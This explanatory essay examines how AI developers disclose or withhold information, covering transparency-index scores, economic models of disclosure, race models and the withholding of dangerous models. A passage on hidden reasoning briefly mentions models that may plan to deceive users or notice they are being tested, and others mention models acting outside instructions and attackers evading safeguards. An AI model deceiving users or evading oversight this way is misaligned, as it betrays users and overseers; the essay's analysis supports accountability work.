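# Secrecy and selective disclosure by AI developers, and what they do to public accountability

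## What developers can disclose, to whom, and how much they do

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Those that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Outsiders learn most of what they know about these models from the developers. A company decides which models to announce, which test results to publish, which customers to mention and when to admit an incident. Legislators have begun to limit these choices only in the past few years.

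AI developers can withhold information in good faith. A full description of a training method helps competitors, and a full description of a safeguard helps people who want to get around it. But withholding the same information can also keep researchers from checking a safety claim or regulators from noticing a danger. The harm depends on what the company withholds and from whom, so it helps to look at what a developer could disclose at each stage of a model's life.

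### From training to release

To build a model, a developer gathers text, code and images, discards much of this material, and runs a learning algorithm over the rest on thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining on this broad collection gives the model general knowledge, and post-training then shapes how it responds to people. The company could already publish where the data came from, whether it bought them or took them from its own users' conversations, how much computation ("compute") the training used, and what it all cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a disclosure in which IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for trial runs to find good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training.

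Developers can also disclose evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Some measure abilities that customers want, such as programming. Others measure risks, such as whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon or how often its safeguards fail under attack. The developer may run every test itself or bring in third-party evaluators. Scores are the most obvious results to publish, but a score is hard to use on its own. Anyone who wants to check it needs the prompts, the code, and the train-test overlap, which is how much of the test was already in the training data. Overlap matters because a model can do well on questions from its training data and still fail on similar new ones.

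A developer's own staff may use a model for real work, such as writing the company's software, before anyone outside the company has access to it. This internal deployment can start while the model is still being tested and continue long after release. The company could disclose that the model exists, what its employees use it for and which safeguards apply. If it does not, outsiders can learn little about an unreleased model, because they have no product to examine.

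Developers often release a model in steps. In a passage that Wan and colleagues reproduce, Google describes a sequence that may run from internal testing to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of its users, and only then more widely. Once a model is released, the useful information concerns how many people use it and for what, which governments hold contracts for it, when the company changes it, and what goes wrong. But a security breach, or a model acting outside its instructions, can also occur before release, during a training run or an internal test, when the developer may be the only witness.

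### The documents and their readers

Developers publish most of their information about a model in a few standard documents. A system card (some companies say model card) describes one model, its test results and its safeguards, and normally appears at release. A technical report resembles a research paper and concentrates on how the company built the model. A safety framework is a policy for all of a developer's models that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of how much danger its models pose, with the supporting evidence and reasoning. It can cover several models, including some deployed internally.

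Readers can learn little about safety from a score in a system card unless the developer has set in advance, in its framework, what score would be too high. In 2025, only seven of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues studied disclosed such thresholds. The documents' titles are also a poor guide to their contents. Many of the companies publish a model card or technical report, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no credit for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

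All of this is public disclosure, which anyone can read. Private disclosure goes only to a regulator, a government institute, a contracted evaluator or business customers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers said they share much more with their customers than they can with the public. Most of the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires from model developers also goes to authorities and business customers. There is a good argument for private disclosure when the information is itself hazardous. A regulator can act on an unpatched weakness in a safeguard, while publishing it would mostly help attackers. But when disclosure is private, nobody else can tell whether the recipient asked hard questions, or any questions at all.

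### What accountability requires

Whether disclosure makes a company accountable depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement still counts as a forum if a parliament can act on the findings. Bovens excludes an account with no possible consequence, which he regards as a "non-committal provision of information". He also argues that transparency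 is not enough, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it.

Missing information can break this relationship at different points. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur break into computer networks, and the company uses it internally anyway. If it has told nobody that the model exists, no regulator knows to ask about it. If it publishes a reassuring score without the test conditions, a forum can ask questions but has little means of judging the answers. If it discloses everything a year late, the forum can question and judge, but too late to change the decision. Even full, prompt disclosure achieves little if it reaches only people who cannot penalise the company or alert someone who can.

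Bovens had European public institutions in mind, and a private company does not owe the public an account as a minister owes one to parliament. Its obligation has to come from a statute, a contract or a promise. Bovens allows for informal and self-imposed obligations, and much AI disclosure has rested on these. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts, for example, that when Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers took up the matter because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

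### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on.) The index covers only the informing step of accountability, measuring how much companies disclose and on which subjects.

For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns one point for each indicator that its public disclosures satisfy. Seven companies wrote reports that addressed the indicators one by one. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents and used an AI agent as a second check.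 Two team members independently scored each indicator for each company. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond to their provisional scores by objecting, clarifying or publishing more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, came next. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored in the middle: Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

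Disclosure differs sharply by subject. The totals don't show this, but listing the indicators in the order of a model's life does. The counts come from Wan and colleagues.

| Stage | Information | Companies disclosing it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Who provided the compute | 9 |
| Training | Size of the training data | 5 |
| Training | Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Training | Cost of building the model | 2 |
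| Testing | Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Testing | Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Testing | Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Testing | Train-test overlap | 0 |
| Release | Stages of the release | 7 |
| After release | Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| After release | Detailed statistics on the amount of use | 0 |

Companies seem to disclose most readily what benefits them. Twelve companies published capability results and four published risk results on time. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because good capability scores help companies sell the product, while a documented risk can be used against them in a lawsuit. Every company also publishes change logs, which make a model easier for customers to build on.

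Stanford HAI names four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society. On average, the companies earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 25% for usage, 26% for compute and 29% for impact. Ten of the thirteen companies published nothing on the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Scores for data and impact were also low in earlier years, averaging 20% and 11% in 2023 and 34% and 15% in 2024, although the indicators have changed since. The average for compute rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 before falling to 26%.

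Anthropic explained its silence on 27 indicators with the same sentence, which said in effect that the information is proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details of the training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that compute figures, combined with a model's size and architecture, could let rivals or attackers work out how Google builds its systems. Wan and colleagues add that several developers face copyright lawsuits, in which any list of training sources would help the plaintiffs. Some of these reasons are persuasive, especially the one about combining figures. Security seems weaker as a general defence, because Anthropic and Google both disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for it, and that information is among the most security-sensitive the index covers.

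IBM's score shows that no technical or legal barrier prevents disclosure on most indicators, but not that disclosure would harm OpenAI or Google as little as it harms IBM. Wan and colleagues go a little too far when they read the spread from 14 to 95 as a sign that transparency is largely a matter of choice and that others could disclose as much as IBM. IBM was describing a model that cost $10 million, and it markets openness about training data to corporate buyers who worry about legal risk. A frontier developer has more to lose by being as open, and fewer customers who would reward it. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most opaque developers.

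The index also has limits as a measure of secrecy. It covers only public disclosure, so a company that disclosed everything to a regulator but nothing to the public would score close to zero. The researchers read documents and cannot audit the practices behind them. Bommasani and colleagues concede that they could not confirm that the model a company put forward as its flagship was its most significant one. Because the index scores a released model, a developer could run a stronger unreleased model internally for months with no effect on its score.

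The index's absolute scores also deserve little weight. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation rules of the EU's AI Act, and the mean was 64%. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models received 31 of 42 points (74%), while the index gave OpenAI 35 of 100 for its flagship o3. The two assessments used different questions and covered different models, and a company can be fairly open about one product while saying little about another.

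### Has disclosure declined?

The average score in the index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. (Wan and colleagues give the 2025 score as 40 in their abstract, and the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41.) Between the last two editions, the team changed the list of companies, the indicators and how it collected information. Each change could have contributed to the 17-point drop without any company becoming more secretive.

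The published scores for the nine companies in both editions isolate the effect of the new list. Their mean fell from 55.3 to 49.2, about six points. The other eleven points, roughly two thirds of the headline fall, come from changes in which companies were in the sample. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

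The six-point drop in the mean may understate the typical company's decline, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The other seven companies all lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than ten points. The median of the nine dropped from 55 to 41.

Part of that drop comes from changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team revised, split or merged older ones to make the remaining 36. The team deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do; in 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in post-training. A developer could therefore have published the same documents in both years and scored lower the second time.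 Only rescoring the 2024 reports against the new indicators would show how much of the drop this explains.

The method of collection also affects the scores. Every company in the 2024 edition wrote its own report, and Bommasani and colleagues calculate that newly disclosed information in those reports added 14.2 points to the average. In 2025 the team had to write six of the thirteen reports itself, and those six companies averaged 25, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. A company can include facts in its report that no search would have found, but secretive companies may also be the ones that decline to write reports, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each explanation contributes to the gap. Mistral's sharp drop is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the company had both stopped writing its own report and changed its flagship from a model that anyone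 could download to one that it keeps on its own servers.

Better evidence of decline comes from facts that companies once disclosed but left out for a later model. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), but not in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and stopped doing so. Meta had reported training on 16,000 chips of a stated type; for Llama 4, it gave the chip type and total hours but not the number of chips, and it released no technical report. None of this evidence depends on how strict the scoring was. However, Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so the cases show that companies have stopped disclosing some information but not how common this is.

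The number of developers that agreed to submit a report fell from 14 of the 19 that the team contacted in 2024 (74%) to 7 of 23 in 2025 (30%). The percentages are hard to compare directly because the list of invited developers changed, but at least four companies that wrote reports in 2024 did not do so in 2025. Microsoft declined, Stability AI did not reply, and Anthropic and Mistral left the team to write theirs. Anthropic still discussed its scores at length, so its case hardly counts as a refusal. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

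Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoid the problem of shifting indicators by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about pretraining, unchanged to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. They used ChatGPT for a first pass over the documents and then checked every score themselves. Ten of the families had successive releases, which allowed 24 comparisons. The later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven. Meta's Llama went from 10 points to 6 and then up to 8, while DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 over its last few releases.

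That leans slightly towards decline. The score fell in 11 of the 17 comparisons where it changed, but chance could easily produce that split. The sample is also only a selection of models, and it excludes closed ones, including the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. The changes in individual disclosures are more informative than the totals. Islam and Zaman counted 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained, and a score can stay the same when losses and gains offset each other. The second and third versions of OLMo, an open-source family, each earned 17 points, yet the third had gained three disclosures and lost three others. A researcher who relies on an earlier report to understand a newer model can therefore go wrong even when the developer looks as open as before.

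The evidence suggests that several large developers, most clearly Meta, have disclosed less since 2024, but that the decline across the industry is much smaller than the headline figure of 17 points implies. Another edition of the index with the same indicators as 2025 would provide stronger evidence. None seems to have appeared yet, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 results. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to record more openness about training data, because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of what they train on.

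## Why companies announce a model when ahead and stay silent when behind

AI companies publish capability scores much more readily than risk results. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly among ordinary sellers. They first argued that hardly any seller should be able to profit from silence.

### If buyers treat silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose a developer has tested its new model and knows its quality, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The developer wants buyers to value the model as highly as possible, and it can either publish the number or keep quiet. It cannot lie, because an auditor or a court would catch it.

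Suppose models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer kept quiet, buyers would value each model at the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing it. Buyers would then know that the silent developers had scores between 0 and 50, and would value their models at 25, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. This repeats, with developers above the average of the remaining silent group publishing each time, until only the worst developer is left, and it gains nothing by hiding its score. Economists call this unravelling.

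The unravelling argument works only if publishing is free, buyers know that the developer has a result, and buyers draw the right conclusion when they don't see it. If these conditions held for AI companies, the public would hardly need disclosure laws, since suspicion alone would force companies to publish their results. But sellers in many markets keep quiet, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review, treats the failure of unravelling as one of the central questions in the field.

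### When publishing has a cost

A company that publishes a result also shows it to its competitors. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows, and economists call that loss a proprietary cost. David Robusto, who compared the documentation of seven AI models for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave this as one reason documentation is often thin. "There is a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy," he said in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. He also mentioned the staff time needed to document every update.

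Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a modest cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simplified version. A developer of quality x that pays a cost c to publish nets x − c. If it stays silent, it gets the value buyers assign to silence, which is t/2 in the example above, where t is the quality threshold for publishing. A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same either way, so t − c = t/2, and t = 2c. At a cost of 15, every developer below 30 stays silent, and a developer at exactly 30 gets 15 whether or not it publishes. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

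Publishing doesn't raise the average price in this model, because buyers already value the whole group correctly and only learn which developer is which. When publishing costs 15 points, 70% of developers publish, and the average developer loses 10.5 points. Smith points out that a company that didn't yet know its own results would therefore prefer to commit to permanent silence. This is a reason to distrust an industry's own view of how much disclosure is sensible. The money is not necessarily lost to society, because when the cost arises from rivals learning something useful, the rivals and their customers gain.

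### When outsiders cannot tell whether a result exists

A company can benefit from silence even when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold facts that would move their company's share price, even when disclosure wouldn't help any competitor, because investors cannot be sure that the managers have the information. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

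Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test. The silent group then contains developers without a result, whose models are worth 50 on average, and developers hiding a result below t, whose models are worth t/2. Buyers value silence at the average of the two, weighted by how common each is:

t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives a threshold of about 41. Even if buyers see only a 10% chance that no result exists, developers with results below about 24 can still hide them.

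Which explanation fits depends on the information. Nobody doubts that OpenAI knows how much compute it used to train a model, so its silence on that subject needs another explanation, such as legal risk or the risk of helping competitors. But outsiders often don't know whether a company has tested for a particular danger. This could help explain why so few companies in the 2025 transparency index published risk results at release, although fear of lawsuits would have the same effect. If Dye's explanation is right, a rule that every developer must run a given test would put pressure on companies to publish the result, even without a rule on publication, because outsiders could no longer assume that a silent company hadn't run the test.

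Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders could not lie, and revealing the number was free, so unravelling should have occurred.

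In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and those who expected receivers to guess generously about hidden numbers withheld more. On average, their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers and journalists rarely get such feedback about AI models. If a company never publishes a poor test result, outsiders may never learn that they overestimated the model. Professional buyers can run their own tests, though, and they have more at stake than people playing a game. The experiment is good evidence that withholding bad results can mislead ordinary people, but it doesn't measure how much an AI company gains by doing so.

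### A market that rewards only the leader

In the examples so far, a developer with a score of 60 earns more than one with a score of 40. Now suppose that customers buy only the best model on offer. If a rival has already published a score of 80, a developer with a 70 earns nothing whether it publishes or not. Buyers' suspicion of silence gives it no reason to publish, because they wouldn't buy its model even if they knew the score. If publishing costs anything, the developer stays silent.

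When developers don't know each other's results, the number of competitors also affects who publishes. Suppose developers are competing for one sale worth 100, publishing costs 15, and only published models can win. With two developers, anyone with a result above 15 publishes. With five, a developer at the threshold wins only if all four others fall below it, so 100 × (t/100)⁴ must equal 15, and the threshold rises to about 62. In Verrecchia's model, only those below 30 stayed silent at the same cost. A crowded race for first place should therefore produce more silence, mostly from companies that expect to lose.

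In real AI markets, customers also care about price, speed, privacy and whether they can run a model on their own machines, so a developer that is behind overall can often find some ranking that it leads. But *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products differ in several ways and customers want different things, a company may keep quiet even if disclosure is free. Disclosure can make customers more willing to switch, which forces prices down for every company.

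It is harder to show that AI companies announce models when they are ahead and stay silent when they are behind. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test. Such a test would have to compare the dates when a company finished and announced a model, along with the best rival scores on both dates. Usually only the company knows when it finished a model. Outsiders also can't count the models that a company finished but never mentioned, which would matter most.

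Individual cases fit the theory but don't prove much. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced a model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, months before its planned release. A company that expects its model to look ordinary by the release date has good reason to announce early, but researchers also like to announce striking results as soon as they have them.

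When a company that is behind announces no new model, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a mediocre one or has nothing ready to show. Google's recent history illustrates this difficulty. According to Fortune (2026), its Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red". By August 2026, Google had fallen behind the leading American models, and Fortune reported stalled models and missed deadlines.

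The index is also evidence against the strong claim that companies always stay silent when behind. Nearly all the companies in it published capability results, and they cannot all have been ahead. Total silence about a released product seems to be rare. Companies that are behind can instead publish selectively, for example by testing several versions privately on a public leaderboard and releasing only the best score. The idea that developers announce when ahead and go quiet when behind is best treated as a reasonable expectation, supported by incentives and a few cases.

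### Reasons to hide a lead

A company that is ahead can also have reasons to stay silent. Smith argues that the decision to disclose depends largely on whether good news for a company is also good news for its competitors. If a developer reveals that it has signed a cheap supply contract for chips, rivals may conclude that they can't match its prices, and cut back, so the developer has a strong reason to tell them. But if it reveals that a new training method works, rivals learn that the method is worth copying, which helps them catch up.

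Most AI announcements contain both discouraging and encouraging news for competitors. A high score may deter them, or convince them that a goal they had thought remote is within reach. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) surveys work that gives several reasons for revealing progress in a research race, such as showing that the company is strong and committed, or frightening cautious rivals into giving up. In the paper's own model, companies compete on a two-stage project that may turn out to be impossible, and they can choose whether to reveal that they have solved the first stage. They may reveal a success that comes soon after the race begins, but they keep later ones secret.

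A company may also worry about people who can restrict it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which an outside party can hurt the company and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of the model's equilibria, companies disclose only middling results. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, suppose a regulator imposes rules that take 60 points off the value of any developer that publishes a quality above 80, but does nothing without published proof. Everyone above 80 now keeps quiet. Their silence raises the value of staying silent to about 43, so everyone below 43 keeps quiet too, and only developers between 43 and 80 publish.

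Outsiders can then no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness, because the silent companies include those with the worst models and those with the best. The public may most need to know about the best models. The numbers are invented, and a real regulator could demand information instead of waiting for it, but the example shows how a rule that applies only to what companies reveal can encourage them to reveal less.

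A developer can also profit from a strong model without selling it. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that a company has an incentive to keep such a model for its own engineers, because selling it could speed up competitors' research. The commentary gives little evidence that any company has held back a model for this reason. A company that announces a model before releasing it can get publicity at once while leaving competitors nothing to use, study or copy until the release.

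Copying is a particular problem for AI developers because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A competitor can send a model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, without stealing the original or learning how its maker trained it. A developer therefore reveals something valuable every time a customer uses the product.

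### Google DeepMind's research papers

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built its reputation on published science, but openness has hurt Google more than most companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). As summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the report said that researchers now needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the delay applied to some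 strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

A six-month wait makes sense as a response to proprietary cost. It gives Google time to build a method into a product before competitors can read about it, though it doesn't keep the method secret forever. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, so even a company that is behind can have something worth hiding if it knows one useful thing that its rivals don't.

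Proprietary cost is a weaker explanation for other withheld papers. Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Customers and regulators could learn a lot from such a paper, but it would do little to help competitors build a better model. Withholding it is the ordinary suppression of bad news that Dye described, which works because nobody outside DeepMind knows the study exists.

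Sherwood News also mentions unpublished research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which doesn't fit the simple theory, since a company would normally have reason to publicise a rival's faults. One possible reason is that each laboratory expects the other to retaliate, so both stay silent and the public sees neither's criticism. The evidence comes from unnamed staff speaking to one newspaper and doesn't include a count of the papers DeepMind delayed or blocked. It is decent evidence that the policy changed, but weaker evidence of how often managers used it to hide embarrassing results.

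Secrecy may also have led some scientists to leave DeepMind. Researchers build careers on their publications, so the freedom to publish is part of a laboratory's appeal. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, calculated for Nolan's article that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

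The rules probably explain only a small part of the departures from DeepMind. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic, which took a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. OpenAI hired 5.7 for each one it lost, although in the transparency index it disclosed less about its flagship model than Google did. Researchers evidently join secretive companies when the work and pay are good enough.

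### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company showed users a summary of the reasoning but withheld the original text. In its announcement, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the raw text for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to be presentable or show unpolished text to the public. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

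Developers have a competitive reason to hide a model's full reasoning, because it gives anyone who wants to copy the model every step to imitate, while a final answer gives them only the solution. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how useful this is when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, which made them much better at mathematics. It released R1 in January 2025 with the raw reasoning visible.

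By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests only four months after OpenAI's preview. OpenAI soon said that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Whether or not DeepSeek had done so, hiding o1's reasoning had not kept a competitor away for long.

Since then, developers have shown more of their models' reasoning in some cases and less in others. In February 2025, OpenAI began to show fuller summaries for another reasoning model, o3-mini, though still not the original text. That same month, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible, then switched to summaries for most users when it released Claude 4 in May. In August 2025, OpenAI let everyone read the raw reasoning of its GPT-OSS models, which were weaker than its best models and free to download, so the company had less to lose. OpenAI has also published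 figures on its pretraining despite the competitive disadvantage, so rivalry does not determine every decision about disclosure.

The fear of copying gained support in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said some of the prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. It had a commercial interest in making these claims about its competitors. If they are accurate, hiding the reasoning makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

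This protection hampers outside researchers, who could otherwise use the raw text to look for signs that a model is planning to deceive its user or has noticed that it is being tested. A summary can leave out those passages. OpenAI can still look for them, but then the public depends on the company to report what it finds. A developer worried about distillation could give the raw text to a few evaluators under contract, which would protect most of its commercial advantage and let someone else check.

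### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

Developers sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that openness would make the race more dangerous. (They also withhold some models for a separate reason, that the models themselves could do harm.) Two mathematical studies of what happens when competitors learn each other's capabilities reach different answers under different conditions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If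 a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any of the n teams' capabilities, even its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s times e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or the maximum of 1 if that is lower. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

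Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

It is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but this is unrealistic because a company that has just tested its model knows roughly how good it is. The last two rows are therefore the useful ones to compare. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column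 and less dangerous in the second.

In this model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the two sides' scores and on m, the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows, the side with the higher score becomes certain to win. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

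When leads are less decisive than that, publicity helps. If competitors learn that they are far apart, they have little to gain from cutting corners, because the laggard probably can't catch up and the leader doesn't need to hurry. Those that learn they are close still race, but each gains less from a small sacrifice of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed that it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented some of that buildup. With Sputnik, public information had the opposite effect. The launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues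 chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases can't test it.

It is hard to say how decisive competition between AI companies is. The lead in ordinary products changes hands often and customers can switch, which suggests that it is not very decisive. It would be much more decisive if the first company to automate its own research could pull away permanently. People who disagree about whether this could happen will also disagree about whether publishing capability scores makes the race safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a reason for caution. As its title indicates, a competitor that learns it is behind may take more risks, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to compete less once the gap is large.

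The teams in both models learn about each other's capabilities. Information about safety can have a different effect, so these results don't support secrecy about everything. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster for all of them. When that risk is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each continues while waiting for the others to give up. They need to know whether their rivals have stopped, and an inspector they all trust could tell them without revealing how capable any company's AI is.

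## Models withheld from release as too dangerous

Developers also withhold some models because they believe the models could do serious harm, mainly through misuse at scale. A skilled hacker can attack only a few targets at a time, but a model with the same skill can work for thousands of customers at once, including many who lack the skill themselves. The developer often can't tell which customers are dangerous, since a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief.

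A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct some mistakes by blocking users, adding safeguards or switching the model off. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. People can copy the weights, train the safeguards away and keep using the result indefinitely. A developer unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has a reason to limit access at first, because it can widen access later but may not be able to narrow it.

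Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Defenders go without a tool that could find flaws before attackers do, independent researchers can't study the model, and the few organisations with access gain an advantage over everyone else. If competitors are close to building something similar, withholding the model delays the risks only briefly.

### The options

A developer has several choices between releasing everything and stopping work.

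| Option | Who can use the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | People misuse any of its abilities, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Release with safeguards | Anyone, but the model refuses some requests | Some attackers get around the safeguards, and some honest users meet refusals |
| Access for vetted users | Selected people or organisations | A vetted user misuses the model or loses control of an account |
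| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The model acts outside its instructions, or someone steals it |
| No further training | Nobody, because the stronger model doesn't exist | A competitor builds it anyway |
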